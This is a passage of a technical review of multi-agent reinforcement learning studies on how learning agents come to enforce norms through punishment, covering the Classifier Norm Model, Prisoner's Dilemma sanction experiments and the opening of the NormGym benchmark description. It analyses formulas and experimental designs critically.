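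*Normative Modules* (2024) describes third-party punishment as costly to the punisher and without direct benefit, and calls people's use of it a fundamental puzzle. Punishment in the berry game poses no such puzzle, because the experimenters reward an agent with 15 points for each marked agent it hits, almost as much as for four healthy berries. The agents do target marked agents, but an agent that only wanted the points would behave the same way as one that cared about the taboo.

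Köster and colleagues reply that the payment can stand for an intrinsic reward, such as the satisfaction people may feel when they punish a wrongdoer. On this reading, the punisher loses 20 material points by zapping, and the zap would count as third-party punishment. But the researchers also count the payment as income when they add up the group's reward. If it were only a feeling, the group would lose 55 points, not 20, from each successful punishment. Total reward would then look worse wherever punishment was common, including early in training with two taboos. The lower rate of poisoning would be unaffected, so it is the safer finding.

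The experiment had no condition in which agents could see marks but earned no reward from them. The closest comparison is the populations without rules, whose agents soon stopped zapping. Agents in the missing condition would probably stop too, since they would lose 20 points with every zap.

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing, and that they have not shown that punishment would evolve. They also did not model how rules emerge. The experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a given rule when they are rewarded for doing so, and that others then learn to follow it. Such a group meets the two-part criterion for a norm, since its agents settle into avoiding certain berries and punish those who eat them, but only because the researchers chose the berries and rewarded the punishers.

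Agents also learn less from the zaps than people learn from sanctions. Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue that a sanction works mainly by showing onlookers what is normative, as when someone tells a friend that a prime minister behaved inappropriately. Köster and colleagues suggest one could read their zaps as messages too, perhaps like a raised eyebrow. But in their game, the violator receives the message as a loss of points, and nothing rewards a bystander for learning from it what the group disapproves of.

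Köster and colleagues point to an idea of Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd to explain where the reward for punishing might come from without an experimenter. If people also punish those who fail to punish, even a slight tendency to copy others' punishments could be enough to sustain enforcement. Köster and colleagues expect their agents would learn this second-order punishment if the game marked those who let a violator go, but they did not test it. Vinitsky and colleagues built the tendency to copy into their agents, which have to learn for themselves what counts as a violation.

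## Agents that learn from public sanctions what their group disapproves of

In the Classifier Norm Model (CNM) of Vinitsky and colleagues, each agent observes which behavior the group as a whole punishes by zapping, learns to predict what it will punish, and receives an internal reward for zapping in line with that prediction. The designers don't specify which behavior the group will punish, but they do build in the reward for punishing it.

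### A game in which everyone sees the zaps

Vinitsky and colleagues take the kind of Markov game described at the start and add a public record of sanctions. In state $s$, let $\mathcal{J}(s)$ be the set of pairs $(i, j)$ such that agent $i$ could zap agent $j$. For each pair, the record has an entry

$$(i, j, c, z),$$

where $c$ is the context of the opportunity and $z$ is 1 if agent $i$ zaps agent $j$ with its next action and 0 if it does not. An entry with $z = 1$ is a disapproval event, and an entry with $z = 0$ is an approval event.

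The context could include everything that agent $i$ has observed and done. In the experiments, it is a single image showing what the agent with the opportunity to sanction sees just before it acts. Every agent receives all the entries, including those for zaps on the far side of the map. The result is a Markov game with public sanctions.

Agents that learn from public sanctions can keep their rewards and policies private. Most methods that reliably get learning agents to cooperate require each agent to know the others' rewards, which may contain personal data or trade secrets. People can't publish a running reward signal, but they can show disapproval publicly, for example by honking. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could use a shared database of such sanctions to adapt to the driving customs of a new city.

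The setting fixes in advance that a zap expresses disapproval, so the agents don't have to learn this. In the 2026 theory of Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, whether a sanction expresses approval or disapproval is a convention that people learn.

### From a record of zaps to a motive

Each agent has its own classifier, a small neural network that takes in a context $c$ and outputs a number $\Psi(c)$ between 0 and 1. With $M$ entries in the record, the main text gives the classifier's loss as

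$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{(c, z)} \left[ z \log \Psi(c) + (1 - z) \log\left(1 - \Psi(c)\right) \right].$$

A classifier's loss is low when it gives high outputs for contexts in which an agent fired and low outputs for the rest. The loss doesn't use the identities of the two agents, so an agent that fires often has more influence on what all the classifiers learn.

The classifier affects behavior through a pseudoreward, which the agent receives in addition to its reward from the game:

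$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi(c) \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi(c) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if the agent does not zap.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that never zaps anyone loses nothing, so the model contains no punishment for failing to punish.

Training then repeats the same cycle:

1. The agents play, and the program cuts each episode into segments of 100 steps. With sixteen agents, a segment contains up to 1,600 opportunities to zap.
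2. Each classifier trains on a random sample of 32 zaps and 1,024 missed opportunities from the whole group.
3. Whenever an agent has an opportunity, its classifier makes a yes-or-no prediction from the previous image. The agent's policy receives this prediction as an extra input.
4. If the agent zaps, the program adds the pseudoreward.
5. The policy trains on the sum of the game's rewards and the pseudorewards.

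The classifiers stop learning after a set number of steps, while the policies continue to learn. The paper's text gives this number as 50 million, but its table of settings for Allelopathic Harvest gives 100 million.

The pseudoreward applies only to punishing. The classifier evaluates what a potential punisher sees, not the agent's own conduct. No internal reward encourages an agent to plant or clean, so a free rider in a CNM group has to learn from its own losses that free riding gets it zapped, as an ordinary learner would.

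### What the 0.5 threshold means

If agents zap free riders at 6% of opportunities, a classifier that minimizes the loss above will output 0.06 for free riders. It would predict a zap only in contexts where agents zap at least half the time. Such contexts may be very rare early in training, so almost every zap would incur the penalty $\beta$, and the agents would mostly learn to stop zapping.

The appendix gives a different loss, which averages over zaps and missed opportunities separately. Without its scaling factor, and with a minus sign that the printed formula lacks, it is

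$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\frac{1}{32} \sum_{\text{zaps}} \log \Psi(c) \; - \; \frac{1}{1024} \sum_{\text{missed}} \log\left(1 - \Psi(c)\right).$$

Zaps and missed opportunities now have equal total weight, however rare zaps are in the game. This changes what an output of 0.5 means.

Let $r_c$ be the zap rate in context $c$, $\bar{r}$ the rate over all opportunities, and $p(c)$ the share of opportunities that occur in that context. The context then accounts for a share $p(c)\, r_c / \bar{r}$ of all zaps and a share $p(c)(1 - r_c)/(1 - \bar{r})$ of all missed opportunities. The output that minimizes the loss is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

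$$\Psi^*(c) = \frac{r_c / \bar{r}}{r_c / \bar{r} + (1 - r_c)/(1 - \bar{r})}.$$

This is at least 0.5 exactly when $r_c \ge \bar{r}$. A context therefore counts as disapproved when agents zap in it at least as often as they do on average. An invented example shows how little punishment this can take:

| Target | Opportunities | Zaps | Zap rate | Best output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
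| Free riders | 2,500 | 150 | 6% | 0.67 | Zap |
| Planters | 7,500 | 150 | 2% | 0.40 | No zap |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | | |

Agents leave free riders alone 94% of the time, yet the classifier labels free riding as disapproved. From then on, agents earn $\alpha$ for zapping a free rider and lose $\beta$ for zapping a planter, so the gap between the two zapping rates should widen. If the rates move to 20% for free riders and 0.5% for planters, the classifier's best outputs become 0.81 and 0.08. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this a runaway bandwagon effect, which ends with most agents supporting a particular norm.

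The threshold is also relative, so unless agents zap equally often in every context, some contexts will be above the average and others below it. With separate averages, a well-trained classifier will therefore always label something as disapproved, even in a group that hardly ever punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues nevertheless warn that nothing in their loss prevents a classifier from labeling everything as approved or everything as disapproved.

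### How rivalry zaps can start a norm

The classifier learns when agents fire but doesn't learn their reasons for firing. Before the pseudoreward has changed their behavior, agents fire at random while exploring, or to win berries. If they fire more often when another agent stands near a ripe berry, the rate of firing in that scene will be above average. The classifier will then predict a zap there, and the pseudoreward will encourage agents to zap rivals near berries even more.

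In the example, the 6% figure for free riders might arise only because they spend more time near contested berries. A classifier that sees the whole image could learn to respond to the berry, to the free rider's gray color, or to both. If it responds only to the berry, the group ends up enforcing something like "keep away from food that others want" rather than a rule against free riding.

Vinitsky and colleagues describe their agent as magnifying norms that happen to occur in early exploratory learning. This describes the mechanism well, but the early patterns may be mere competition rather than norms. The magnified pattern can still be a norm, because how a pattern began doesn't determine whether it is a norm now. Many human customs may also have begun in someone's self-interest. However, a researcher who finds CNM agents zapping free riders can't assume that the group ever disapproved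 of free riding for its own sake.

### Two games and the price of an unapproved zap

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in the version of Allelopathic Harvest with sixteen agents and three colors, and in Clean Up with Startup Problem. In the second game, the river contains two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more unequal the amounts of the two kinds are, and don't grow at all when the amounts are equal. If half the agents clean one kind and half the other, their work cancels out. The agents therefore have to agree on which kind to clean, but each would still prefer to eat while the others clean. An agent takes on the color of the pollution it last cleaned.

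(The printed formula for apple growth does not fit this description. With shares $x$ and $y$ of the two kinds, it gives the chance of an apple as $0.05 \times (1 - 0.25\,(xy)^{10})$, which is practically 0.05 for any mixture. If 0.25 should divide $xy$ inside the power, growth would be zero for an even mixture, as described.)

In both games, the first zap to hit an agent freezes it for 25 steps, and a second fines it 10 points. A single-color berry field yields about 0.04 ripe berries per agent per step, so a frozen agent loses roughly one berry. Nearly all of the deterrent therefore comes from the second hit. Free riders would face far more pressure in a group where bystanders also fire at already frozen agents than in one where they don't, even if both groups started with the same number of first hits.

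The size of the pseudoreward relative to the food differs a lot between the games:

| | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up with Startup Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Value of food | 1 or 2 per berry | 1 per apple |
| $\alpha$, for a zap in line with the classifier | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| $\beta$, for a zap against it | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Groups with the model / without it | 20 / 20 | 10 / 10 |
| Freeze step in the table of settings | 100 million | 50 million |

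In Allelopathic Harvest, even an agent with a fully trained classifier can gain by zapping a rival in a context that the group does not punish, where the classifier predicts no zap. Suppose the agent and a neighbor both want a berry worth 2. Ignoring the time it takes to fire, zapping the neighbor is worthwhile if it raises the agent's chance of getting the berry by more than 20 percentage points, because the break-even gain is $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. For a berry worth 1, the threshold is 40 points.

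In Clean Up, a zap that goes against the classifier must gain the agent more than two apples to be worthwhile. A zap can still gain that much, since a frozen rival eats nothing for 25 steps, but this happens much less often. A zap that agrees with the classifier earns as much as an apple. If the classifier has learned to predict zaps at contested apples, the pseudoreward gives agents a strong incentive to zap there, on top of the one they already had.

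### Which colors the groups settled on

Vinitsky and colleagues used balanced accuracy to measure how well the classifiers predict zaps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on zaps and the accuracy on missed opportunities, so a classifier that always predicts "no zap" scores only 50%, even though it would be right 97% of the time in the invented example.

The classifiers learned quickly. The researchers chose when to freeze them by training one without freezing it and finding when its balanced accuracy passed 90%. In the example, a classifier given only whether the target was a free rider would reach about 63%, so the real zaps were much easier to predict, perhaps because agents fired mainly in a small set of situations.

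High accuracy is weaker evidence of a norm once the pseudoreward is on, because the agents receive the classifier's prediction as an input and earn a reward for acting on it. Vinitsky and colleagues found that accuracy converged rapidly as agents adjusted their zapping to the classifier. Accuracy also stayed fairly high after the classifier was frozen, which they take as a sign that the norm drifted little. But the pseudoreward kept rewarding agents for matching the frozen classifier, so one would expect their zaps to keep matching it.

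The groups' behavior in the game is more informative. In Allelopathic Harvest, CNM groups earned more than ordinary learners, without counting the pseudoreward. The most common color covered more than half of the field on average in the second half of an episode. This average doesn't determine the harvest, which depends on the square of each color's share. A field with 50% of one color and 25% of each of the others yields only about 12% more than an even mixture, while a single-color field yields three times as much as an even mixture. Groups that came close to a single color would therefore account for most of the gain.

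Plots of the color shares fit this reading. Without the model, groups stayed nearer to an even mixture, which can mean either that nobody was planting or that agents were undoing each other's work. Groups with the model moved toward one color and mostly stayed there. Most of the change happened in the first 100 million steps. After that, one group fell back to complete free riding and a few shifted slightly.

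Some groups settled on blue, although every agent preferred red or green. An all-blue field is worth about 0.61 points per step to the group, compared with about 0.91 for an all-red field if the agents share the berries equally. Blue is still much better than no agreement, since an even mixture is worth at most 0.34 points per step, even if every red and green berry goes to an agent that prefers it.

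The blue fields are good evidence of a convention. Agents that followed only their own taste would never plant blue, so these agents must have been responding to what others planted or punished. The fields also show that the model does not select the best option. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain how it selects an equilibrium, and that in some games it might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

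In Clean Up, the CNM groups concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more than ordinary learners. The model increased total zapping in this game but not in Allelopathic Harvest, possibly because the pseudorewards differ in relative size. A zap in line with the classifier earns as much as an apple in Clean Up, but only a fifth as much as the lowest-reward berry in Allelopathic Harvest.

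### Whom the agents zapped

To test whether deviations draw disapproval, Vinitsky and colleagues calculated two differences in zap rates:

$$D_1 = p(\text{zapped} \mid \text{gray}) - p(\text{zapped} \mid \text{dominant color}),$$

$$D_2 = p(\text{zapped} \mid \text{second color}) - p(\text{zapped} \mid \text{dominant color}).$$

$D_1$ concerns the free-rider problem. If $D_1$ is positive, an agent that stops eating and starts planting the group's color will get zapped less. $D_2$ concerns the choice of color. If $D_2$ is positive, an agent that already plants will get zapped less by planting the color most others plant.

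Agents with the model had a clear incentive to avoid free riding early in training in Allelopathic Harvest, and an even stronger incentive to stay with the dominant color. An earlier version of the paper, which reports ratios instead of differences, also covers Clean Up. The incentive against free riding in that game was noisier but still visible later in training.

$D_2$ is better evidence of targeted punishment than $D_1$. Gray agents tend to be near contested berries, so competition could explain many of the zaps they receive. Agents in the second color and agents in the dominant color have both been planting, so they should be in more similar places, and competition alone gives less reason to zap one rather than the other.

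An agent that plants green in a mostly red field still gives other agents some reason to zap it. It probably prefers green, and it may spend its time around the few green plants, where it competes with other agents that prefer green. It also slows the ripening of the red berries that its neighbors are waiting for, so neighbors that zap it are protecting their own harvest. Both differences depend only on the target's color, so they can't distinguish zaps by a neighbor that lost berries from zaps by a bystander that lost almost nothing. Even a large $D_2$ could consist entirely of direct punishment.

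The appendix lacks the promised details on Bayes' rule, so it is also unclear whether these rates are per agent or per opportunity. $D_2$ also becomes unreliable late in training, when nearly all agents are red and few may still wear the second color.

The classifier's design also limits which norms could appear in the data, because it takes a single image as input. An image shows an agent's color, its position and the berries around it, but not who fired first or whose turn it is. A group of CNM agents could learn to punish blue planters, but could not learn a rule against starting fights unless attackers looked different. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on short videos could identify a wider range of norms.

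### Changing one part of the model at a time

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the model matter by training ten groups of each of three variants in Clean Up, where training is faster because there are fewer agents.

| Variant | Effect on the group's return |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | A large early rise, followed by a rapid decline |
| Each agent learns only from zaps it experiences itself | Better than ordinary learners, worse than with public sanctions |
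| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.9 | Slightly lower than with the standard values, still better than ordinary learners |

The decline in the first variant means that the model keeps its benefits only with the freeze. Vinitsky and colleagues propose two explanations but could not decide between them. The classifier may forget how to treat a behavior that has disappeared, or it may learn that cooperators deserve punishment because agents who are still exploring continue to hit them by chance.

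With a relative threshold, the second could happen even if agents don't change how they treat anyone. In the example with planters and free riders, suppose the planters' 2% zap rate averages a rate of 2.8% near a contested berry, where a third of the opportunities arise, and 1.6% elsewhere. The overall average is 3%, so the classifier approves of planters in both places. Now suppose most free riders start planting, which cuts free riders' share of the opportunities from 25% to 1%, while every zap rate stays the same. The overall average falls to about 2.0%. The rate for planters near a contested berry is now above that average, so the classifier begins to recommend zapping them, even though they complied with the norm that removed most of the free riders.

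The freeze prevents this, but it also makes the stability of the norm harder to interpret. After the freeze, the classifier rewards zaps in the same contexts for the rest of training, whatever the group does. If agents keep punishing free riders for hundreds of millions of steps, this may be only because they are still rewarded for it. In the variant without a freeze, which is closer to a group that has to maintain its own norm, the agents did not keep their gains.

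The second variant tests whether sanctions have to be public. When an agent gets zapped, it receives the image that its punisher saw and trains its classifier on that. It has far fewer examples to learn from, so it probably learns the norm more slowly and less reliably. The groups still did better than ordinary learners, so making every sanction public helps but is not essential. However, seeing the punisher's view is a considerable advantage, because an agent that saw only its own surroundings would find it harder to tell what had provoked the zap.

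*Altared Environments* adds an "altar" to Allelopathic Harvest. The altar is a visible feature that shows agents which behavior the rules classify as a violation. Agents with an altar cooperated better than agents under hidden rules, and both groups did better than agents without rules. This suggests that finding out the rule is an obstacle for learning agents, separate from whether they have any reason to enforce it.

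In the third variant, the penalty for a zap that goes against the classifier is smaller than the value of an apple, so an agent can come out ahead if the zap gains it one extra apple. The group's return fell only a little, which suggests that the model still works with some self-interested zapping. This is reassuring for Allelopathic Harvest, where the standard settings already allow such zapping.

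### A motive supplied by the designers

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* notes that the model assumes the motivation to sanction in line with the group, while the content of the norm emerges from learning. That content is a real result, since nobody told any group to grow blue berries, but CNM agents punish what their group punishes because they earn a pseudoreward for it. The relative threshold also makes it almost certain that they will find something to punish. These groups therefore meet the second part of the criterion, that departures draw disapproval, much more easily than agents that receive only the game's rewards.

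Vinitsky and colleagues defend the assumption by citing evidence that people are motivated to copy others' punishments. The Quebec participants of Désilets and colleagues partly fit this, since they copied how others punished but not what others punished. If people do have this motive, the model is a fair way to study its consequences. It shows that copying others' punishments can turn a weak pattern into a strong one and help a group out of a social dilemma, but it can't show where the tendency to copy comes from.

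Punishment may instead be strategic. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) studies agents that learn norms without sanctions, and it distinguishes two things sanctions could add: evidence that a norm exists and a motive for others to comply. A sophisticated agent might therefore punish to influence others' beliefs by showing support for a norm that benefits it. Such an agent would need no pseudoreward, but it would not strictly be a third party, since it would expect to gain from the punishment later.

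When a CNM agent is zapped, it loses food or points and may change its conduct. The rest of the group learns from the zap whom to punish, but not how to behave. An agent that sees many zaps on free riders gets better at zapping free riders, but may go on free riding until others zap it. In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, someone who hears about a sanction becomes less likely to do what was punished.

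Whether these zaps count as third-party punishment depends on each punisher's stake, which the experiments did not measure. An agent that zaps a distant blue planter and receives only the pseudoreward gains nothing material, so it would qualify. An agent that zaps a gray neighbor beside a ripe berry receives the same pseudoreward but may also get the berry.

Part of the benefit may come from the penalty $\beta$ rather than from the motive to punish. The penalty discourages agents from zapping planters, and planters who are left alone can plant more. In Allelopathic Harvest the total number of zaps hardly changed, so the gain could come from more zaps on free riders, fewer on planters, or both. Setting $\alpha$, the reward for punishing, to zero while keeping $\beta$ would separate these effects. If groups did nearly as well without that reward, the benefit would come mainly from restraint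 toward those who cooperate. Vinitsky and colleagues always changed the two values together, so their experiments do not settle this.

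## Direct and third-party punishment compared in simpler learning games

Direct and third-party punishment are easy to tell apart when agents interact in pairs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Small games like this also make it easier to see who decided that a behavior was an offense and what the punishers gained.

### Victims and bystanders in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Dasgupta and Musolesi trained populations of five agents for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and repeated every experiment twenty times. In each round, paired agents cooperate or defect, and a punishment stage follows. With direct punishment, each agent may punish its partner. With third-party punishment, the program draws two uninvolved agents for each pair, and each decides whether to punish one of the two players.

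The agents learn with deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the discounted reward each action will bring. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Each agent has separate networks for choosing partners, playing and punishing. The punishing network receives only the two moves made in the game the agent is judging.

Every agent also has a public reputation. It rises by 1 when the agent cooperates and by 2 when it punishes a defector. It falls by 1 when the agent defects and by 3 when it punishes a cooperator. In some conditions, agents use these reputations to pick a partner at the start of each episode, and the chosen agent can't refuse. In the others, the program pairs them at random. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with and without partner selection.

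### Why unpaid punishment disappeared

An agent that punishes loses 10 points and takes only 3 from the target. In the experiments with people, each point the punisher gave up took 3 from the target. An agent that punishes a defector gets a bonus to offset its 10-point loss, and Dasgupta and Musolesi compared bonuses of 7 and 12 points.

| Target and bonus | Punisher | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
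| Defector, bonus of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Defector, bonus of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Cooperator, no bonus | −10 | −3 | −13 |

With the smaller bonus, no population learned to punish, and none settled into cooperation. With the larger one, all of them did both.

The failure illustrates the second-order free-rider problem. Everyone benefits when punishment deters defection, but only the punisher gives up points to punish. Suppose that punishing takes a net $c$ points from the punisher and later brings a group of $n$ agents a total benefit $B$, spread evenly. The punisher's net gain is $B/n - c$. With five agents and $c = 3$, $B$ has to exceed 15 points for the punisher to gain. An agent that leaves the punishing to others gets the same $B/n$ without losing any points, so selfish learners tend to stop punishing. A victim that punishes may also get better treatment from its partner in the remaining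 rounds, whereas a third party gets only its share of the group's benefit. Punishing agents that fail to punish raises the same problem, because it also takes points from the punisher.

Agents chosen as partners play more games, so reputation could in principle have made up for the points that punishers lost. But agents choose partners only once every ten rounds. At the study's discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, which may be too little to offset a guaranteed loss of 3 points now.

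The larger bonus makes punishment profitable, as the bounty for zapping marked agents does in the taboo berry game, so the uninvolved punishers are third parties only in the sense that the defection didn't harm them. The designers also decided what counts as an offense by attaching the bonus to defection.

### More cooperation, less reward

With the larger bonus, the type of punishment affected how quickly cooperation arose and how much reward it left.

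| | Direct | Third-party | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early punishment | Often hits cooperators | Mostly hits defectors | Mostly hits defectors |
| Cooperation at the end | High, but the lowest of the three | Higher | Highest, and reached first |
| Total reward at the end | Highest | In between | Lowest |

Populations with direct punishment defected for a long time. They began to punish defectors more from about episode 140, and cooperation spread rapidly around episode 350. After that they rarely punished. Populations with third-party punishment cooperated earlier but never stopped punishing cooperators. Each such mistake loses the group 13 points, so these populations ended up with less reward despite cooperating more.

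Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that direct and third-party punishment work better together. However, populations with both had twice as many opportunities to punish, which alone could explain why they cooperated soonest. A fairer test would compare having two third-party judges for each player with having one third-party judge and the victim.

The comparison between direct and third-party punishment has a similar weakness. When third parties could punish, agents saw their partner's reputation and last move before deciding whether to cooperate, but with direct punishment alone they saw moves but not reputations. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each type of population the inputs that worked best for it, so the difference in cooperation may partly be due to what the agents could see.

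### Were defectors punished more than cooperators?

The study reports the share of punishments that hit defectors, not the rate at which agents punished defectors. Early on, this share was lowest in the direct populations, even though defection was common. Random punishment would have hit many defectors at that stage, so the low share suggests that the agents had not yet learned whom to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi report that these agents later punished only defectors.

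With third-party punishment, the share of punishments that fell on defectors started high and dropped as cooperation spread. Like Wu's punishment accuracy, this share depends on how common offenders are, so the drop doesn't mean the punishers became less selective. If they always punish 90% of defectors and 10% of cooperators, the share is 90% when half the players defect but only 32% when 5% do.

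Dasgupta and Musolesi think that cooperation spread too fast for third parties to see enough defectors to learn from. Random exploration may also have contributed. The punishing network makes at least 20% of its choices at random throughout training, and half of those would be punishments, so agents would punish at least one cooperator in ten by chance. The same should be true of direct punishment, but agents in that condition ended up punishing only defectors. These results are hard to reconcile unless the counts leave out random choices.

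Partner selection made less difference than the type of punishment. Agents in all populations learned to choose cooperators but didn't generally favor punishers. Partner selection reduced swings in cooperation under direct punishment and slightly delayed cooperation under third-party punishment.

When both types were available, agents chose partners who had punished defectors as third parties more often than partners who had punished them as victims. Dasgupta and Musolesi take this to mean that agents value third-party punishers more. But the network that chooses partners receives only their reputations, and punishing a defector adds 2 points in either case, so the network can't directly distinguish the two types.

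### Sanctions that pay for unattractive work

In Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, the agents choose only a role, not whether to punish. In one game, they live on a grid and can be foragers, hunters, cleaners or soldiers. Hunting brings in more food than foraging but works only if enough neighbors also hunt. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing directly, but without them waste would reduce everyone's food and attackers would steal it.

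Each agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each role and usually picks the role with the highest estimate. After every step, the agents sanction their eight neighbors according to a matrix $S$. The entry $s_{k\ell}$ is the amount of food that an agent in role $k$ gives to a neighbor in role $\ell$, or takes from it if the entry is negative. With four roles, there are 16 possible rules, one for each entry. Sanctions only transfer food between agents, so the punisher gains whatever the punished agent loses.

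A separate search finds the matrix. It starts with random entries, makes a small change, lets a group of agents learn their roles under the new matrix, and keeps the change if it improves

$$F(S) = R - \lambda \lVert S \rVert_0,$$

where $R$ is the group's average payoff, $\lVert S \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero rules and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for having many of them. Yaman and colleagues interpret this search as cultural evolution, in which groups with better norms do better.

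Without sanctions, all the agents became foragers. Where there was neither waste nor attack, a single rule was enough to turn them all into hunters. Hunters took food from foragers, or foragers gave food to hunters. Where waste built up, one matrix found by the search had two rules:

- A hunter takes 1.45 from each neighboring forager.
- A hunter gives 0.60 to each neighboring cleaner.

A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters would then receive 4.8 per step. A hunter can earn 6 when there is no waste, but waste can eventually reduce that to zero. The payments therefore make cleaning worthwhile for an agent that cares only about its own food. Groups with sanctions also did better than groups of altruists, whose agents tried to maximize their neighbors' payoffs. The groups with sanctions came closest to the best role distributions found by a direct search.

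The method was less reliable in a second game, about sharing a pasture. With the penalty on complexity, only 4 of 30 runs in one setting and 7 of 30 in another produced rules that kept the pasture alive.

Yaman and colleagues define a social norm as a pattern of sanctioning that everyone in the group applies, and they count each matrix as a distinct norm. This definition doesn't require the agents to expect or approve of anything. The agents also don't learn to distinguish sanctions from other losses. A forager that loses food to a hunter lowers its estimate of the reward from foraging, as it would after a bad harvest.

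This definition of a norm is very easy to satisfy. In one version of the pasture game, the grass can't regrow, so no rule can help. Without the penalty on complexity, the search in that version ended with random matrices, which would also count as norms.

The model avoids second-order free riding because no hunter can withhold a transfer to a cleaner. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a metanorm, a norm that requires everyone to enforce the group's other norms. They cite evidence that people have such metanorms, but the model doesn't show how one could arise among selfish learners. It does show that a suitable set of transfers can lead selfish learners into roles they would otherwise avoid.

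### Punishing whatever lowers one's own reward

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, let each agent learn for itself what to treat as defection. For every other agent, it trains a network to predict which of that agent's possible actions would hurt it most. The network's output $\sigma$ assigns a probability to each action and maximizes

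$$E[-r] + \beta H(\sigma),$$

where $r$ is the would-be punisher's own reward and $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, which keeps the network from putting all the probability on one action. If $r(a)$ is the reward the punisher gets when the other agent takes action $a$, the best output is

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{e^{-r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-r(a')/\beta}}.$$

An action counts as defection if its probability exceeds $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of available actions.

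For example, in a five-player public goods game, each one-point contribution gives every player 0.6 points, so a player who doesn't contribute leaves each of the others 0.6 points worse off. There are two possible actions, and the network assigns more than half the probability to not contributing, which the agent treats as defection.

The designers define defection as harm to the punisher, and each learner works out which actions meet that definition. As with the Classifier Norm Model, the threshold is relative, so if two actions both help the punisher, the less helpful one counts as defection.

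This definition rules out third-party punishment in the strict sense. If another agent's action does not affect the punisher's reward, every action gets the same probability and none exceeds the threshold. In practice, estimation errors could push one action slightly above it. The punishment could then be severe, because its size depends on how the action compares with the worst one available, not on how much harm it does.

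The agents then punish according to a formula rather than by learned choice. The punisher loses up to $c$ points and the target up to $\delta$. Every agent starts by punishing all the defections it sees, but punishes less often if defections don't decline. Punishment of a partner that always defects therefore fades. An observer who saw only the later rounds might mistake this for approval, although the agent stopped punishing because it didn't reduce defection.

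In the public goods game, if all four other players fully punish a defection, contributing changes a player's expected reward by

$$0.6 - 1 + 4\delta,$$

which is positive when the fine $\delta$ exceeds 0.1. In the experiments, fines of at least 0.3 produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4 points. A fine of 0.2 was enough only when punishing cost 0.4 or less. The formula omits the cost of punishing because a player's own contribution doesn't affect how much it has to spend on punishing others.

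Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four games with maps. In the Coin Game, two agents each get 1 point for any coin they take, but an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of its color. The group's reward was 24.6 with the trained predictor and 0.01 with a random one. Replacing the predictor also greatly reduced reward in the other three games, so the benefit depended on which actions the agents punished. When all agents used the method, changing how often they punished hardly affected the results, because little defection was left to punish.

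In the Coin Game, both agents with the Classifier Norm Model learned to punish every action to earn the pseudoreward and never learned to collect coins. This result is plausible because Vinitsky and colleagues had warned that their classifier might come to disapprove of everything. However, Tang and colleagues attribute the model to the division-of-labor paper, which doesn't contain it, so it is unclear how closely their version follows the original.

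### Who defines the offense, who pays and who gains

| | Dasgupta and Musolesi | Yaman and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines an offense | The designers' bonus for punishing defectors | The matrix that a search finds for the group | Each agent's estimate of what hurts it |
| What decides whether to punish | The agent's learned policy | The matrix | A fixed formula |
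| Who pays | The target, and the punisher before its bonus | The target | The punisher and the target |
| Who gains directly | The punisher, with the larger bonus | The punisher | Nobody |

Tang and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume, as earlier methods did, that punishment benefits the punisher. Their own agents lose reward when they punish, but they can't decide to stop. At most, an agent could learn to avoid punishing by staying where it can't see defectors, since the punishment formula applies only to agents in view. Persistent punishment in these games is therefore not evidence that selfish learners will give up reward to punish.

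Only Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could refuse to punish, and they did so when punishing left them worse off. Combining the two designs would make a more demanding test. Each agent's predictor would learn which actions hurt others, rather than which hurt the agent itself, and the agent would then choose whether to give up reward to punish those actions. If it kept punishing at a loss without a bonus, its immediate gain could not explain why.

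## Inferring a hidden rule from public sanctions: NormGym

Punishment can sustain a norm among newcomers only if they can work out from it what the group disapproves of, which is not easy. The players in Valencia who could punish but not send messages left one another unsure what the punishment was for, and agents with the Classifier Norm Model learned from public zaps whom to punish but not how to act. The *NormGym* benchmark tests language models for normative competence, the ability to infer from interaction what a group enforces and to adjust one's behavior accordingly.

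### A café with an unwritten rule

The newcomer is a language model that moves around a small grid laid out as a café. The café holds 6 to 10 agents, all scripted except the newcomer. Each agent wears orange, green or blue to show its social group and has two goals to reach in order, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door. At every step, an agent moves one square or waits.

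One of 50 hidden rules applies to everyone. The rules are arbitrary, like the taboo on the harmless berry, so a model can't simply recall them from its training data. They come in four families:

| Family | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two consecutive steps |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter forms a staircase to the right |
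| Allocation | 11 | Seats fill up in order from left to right |

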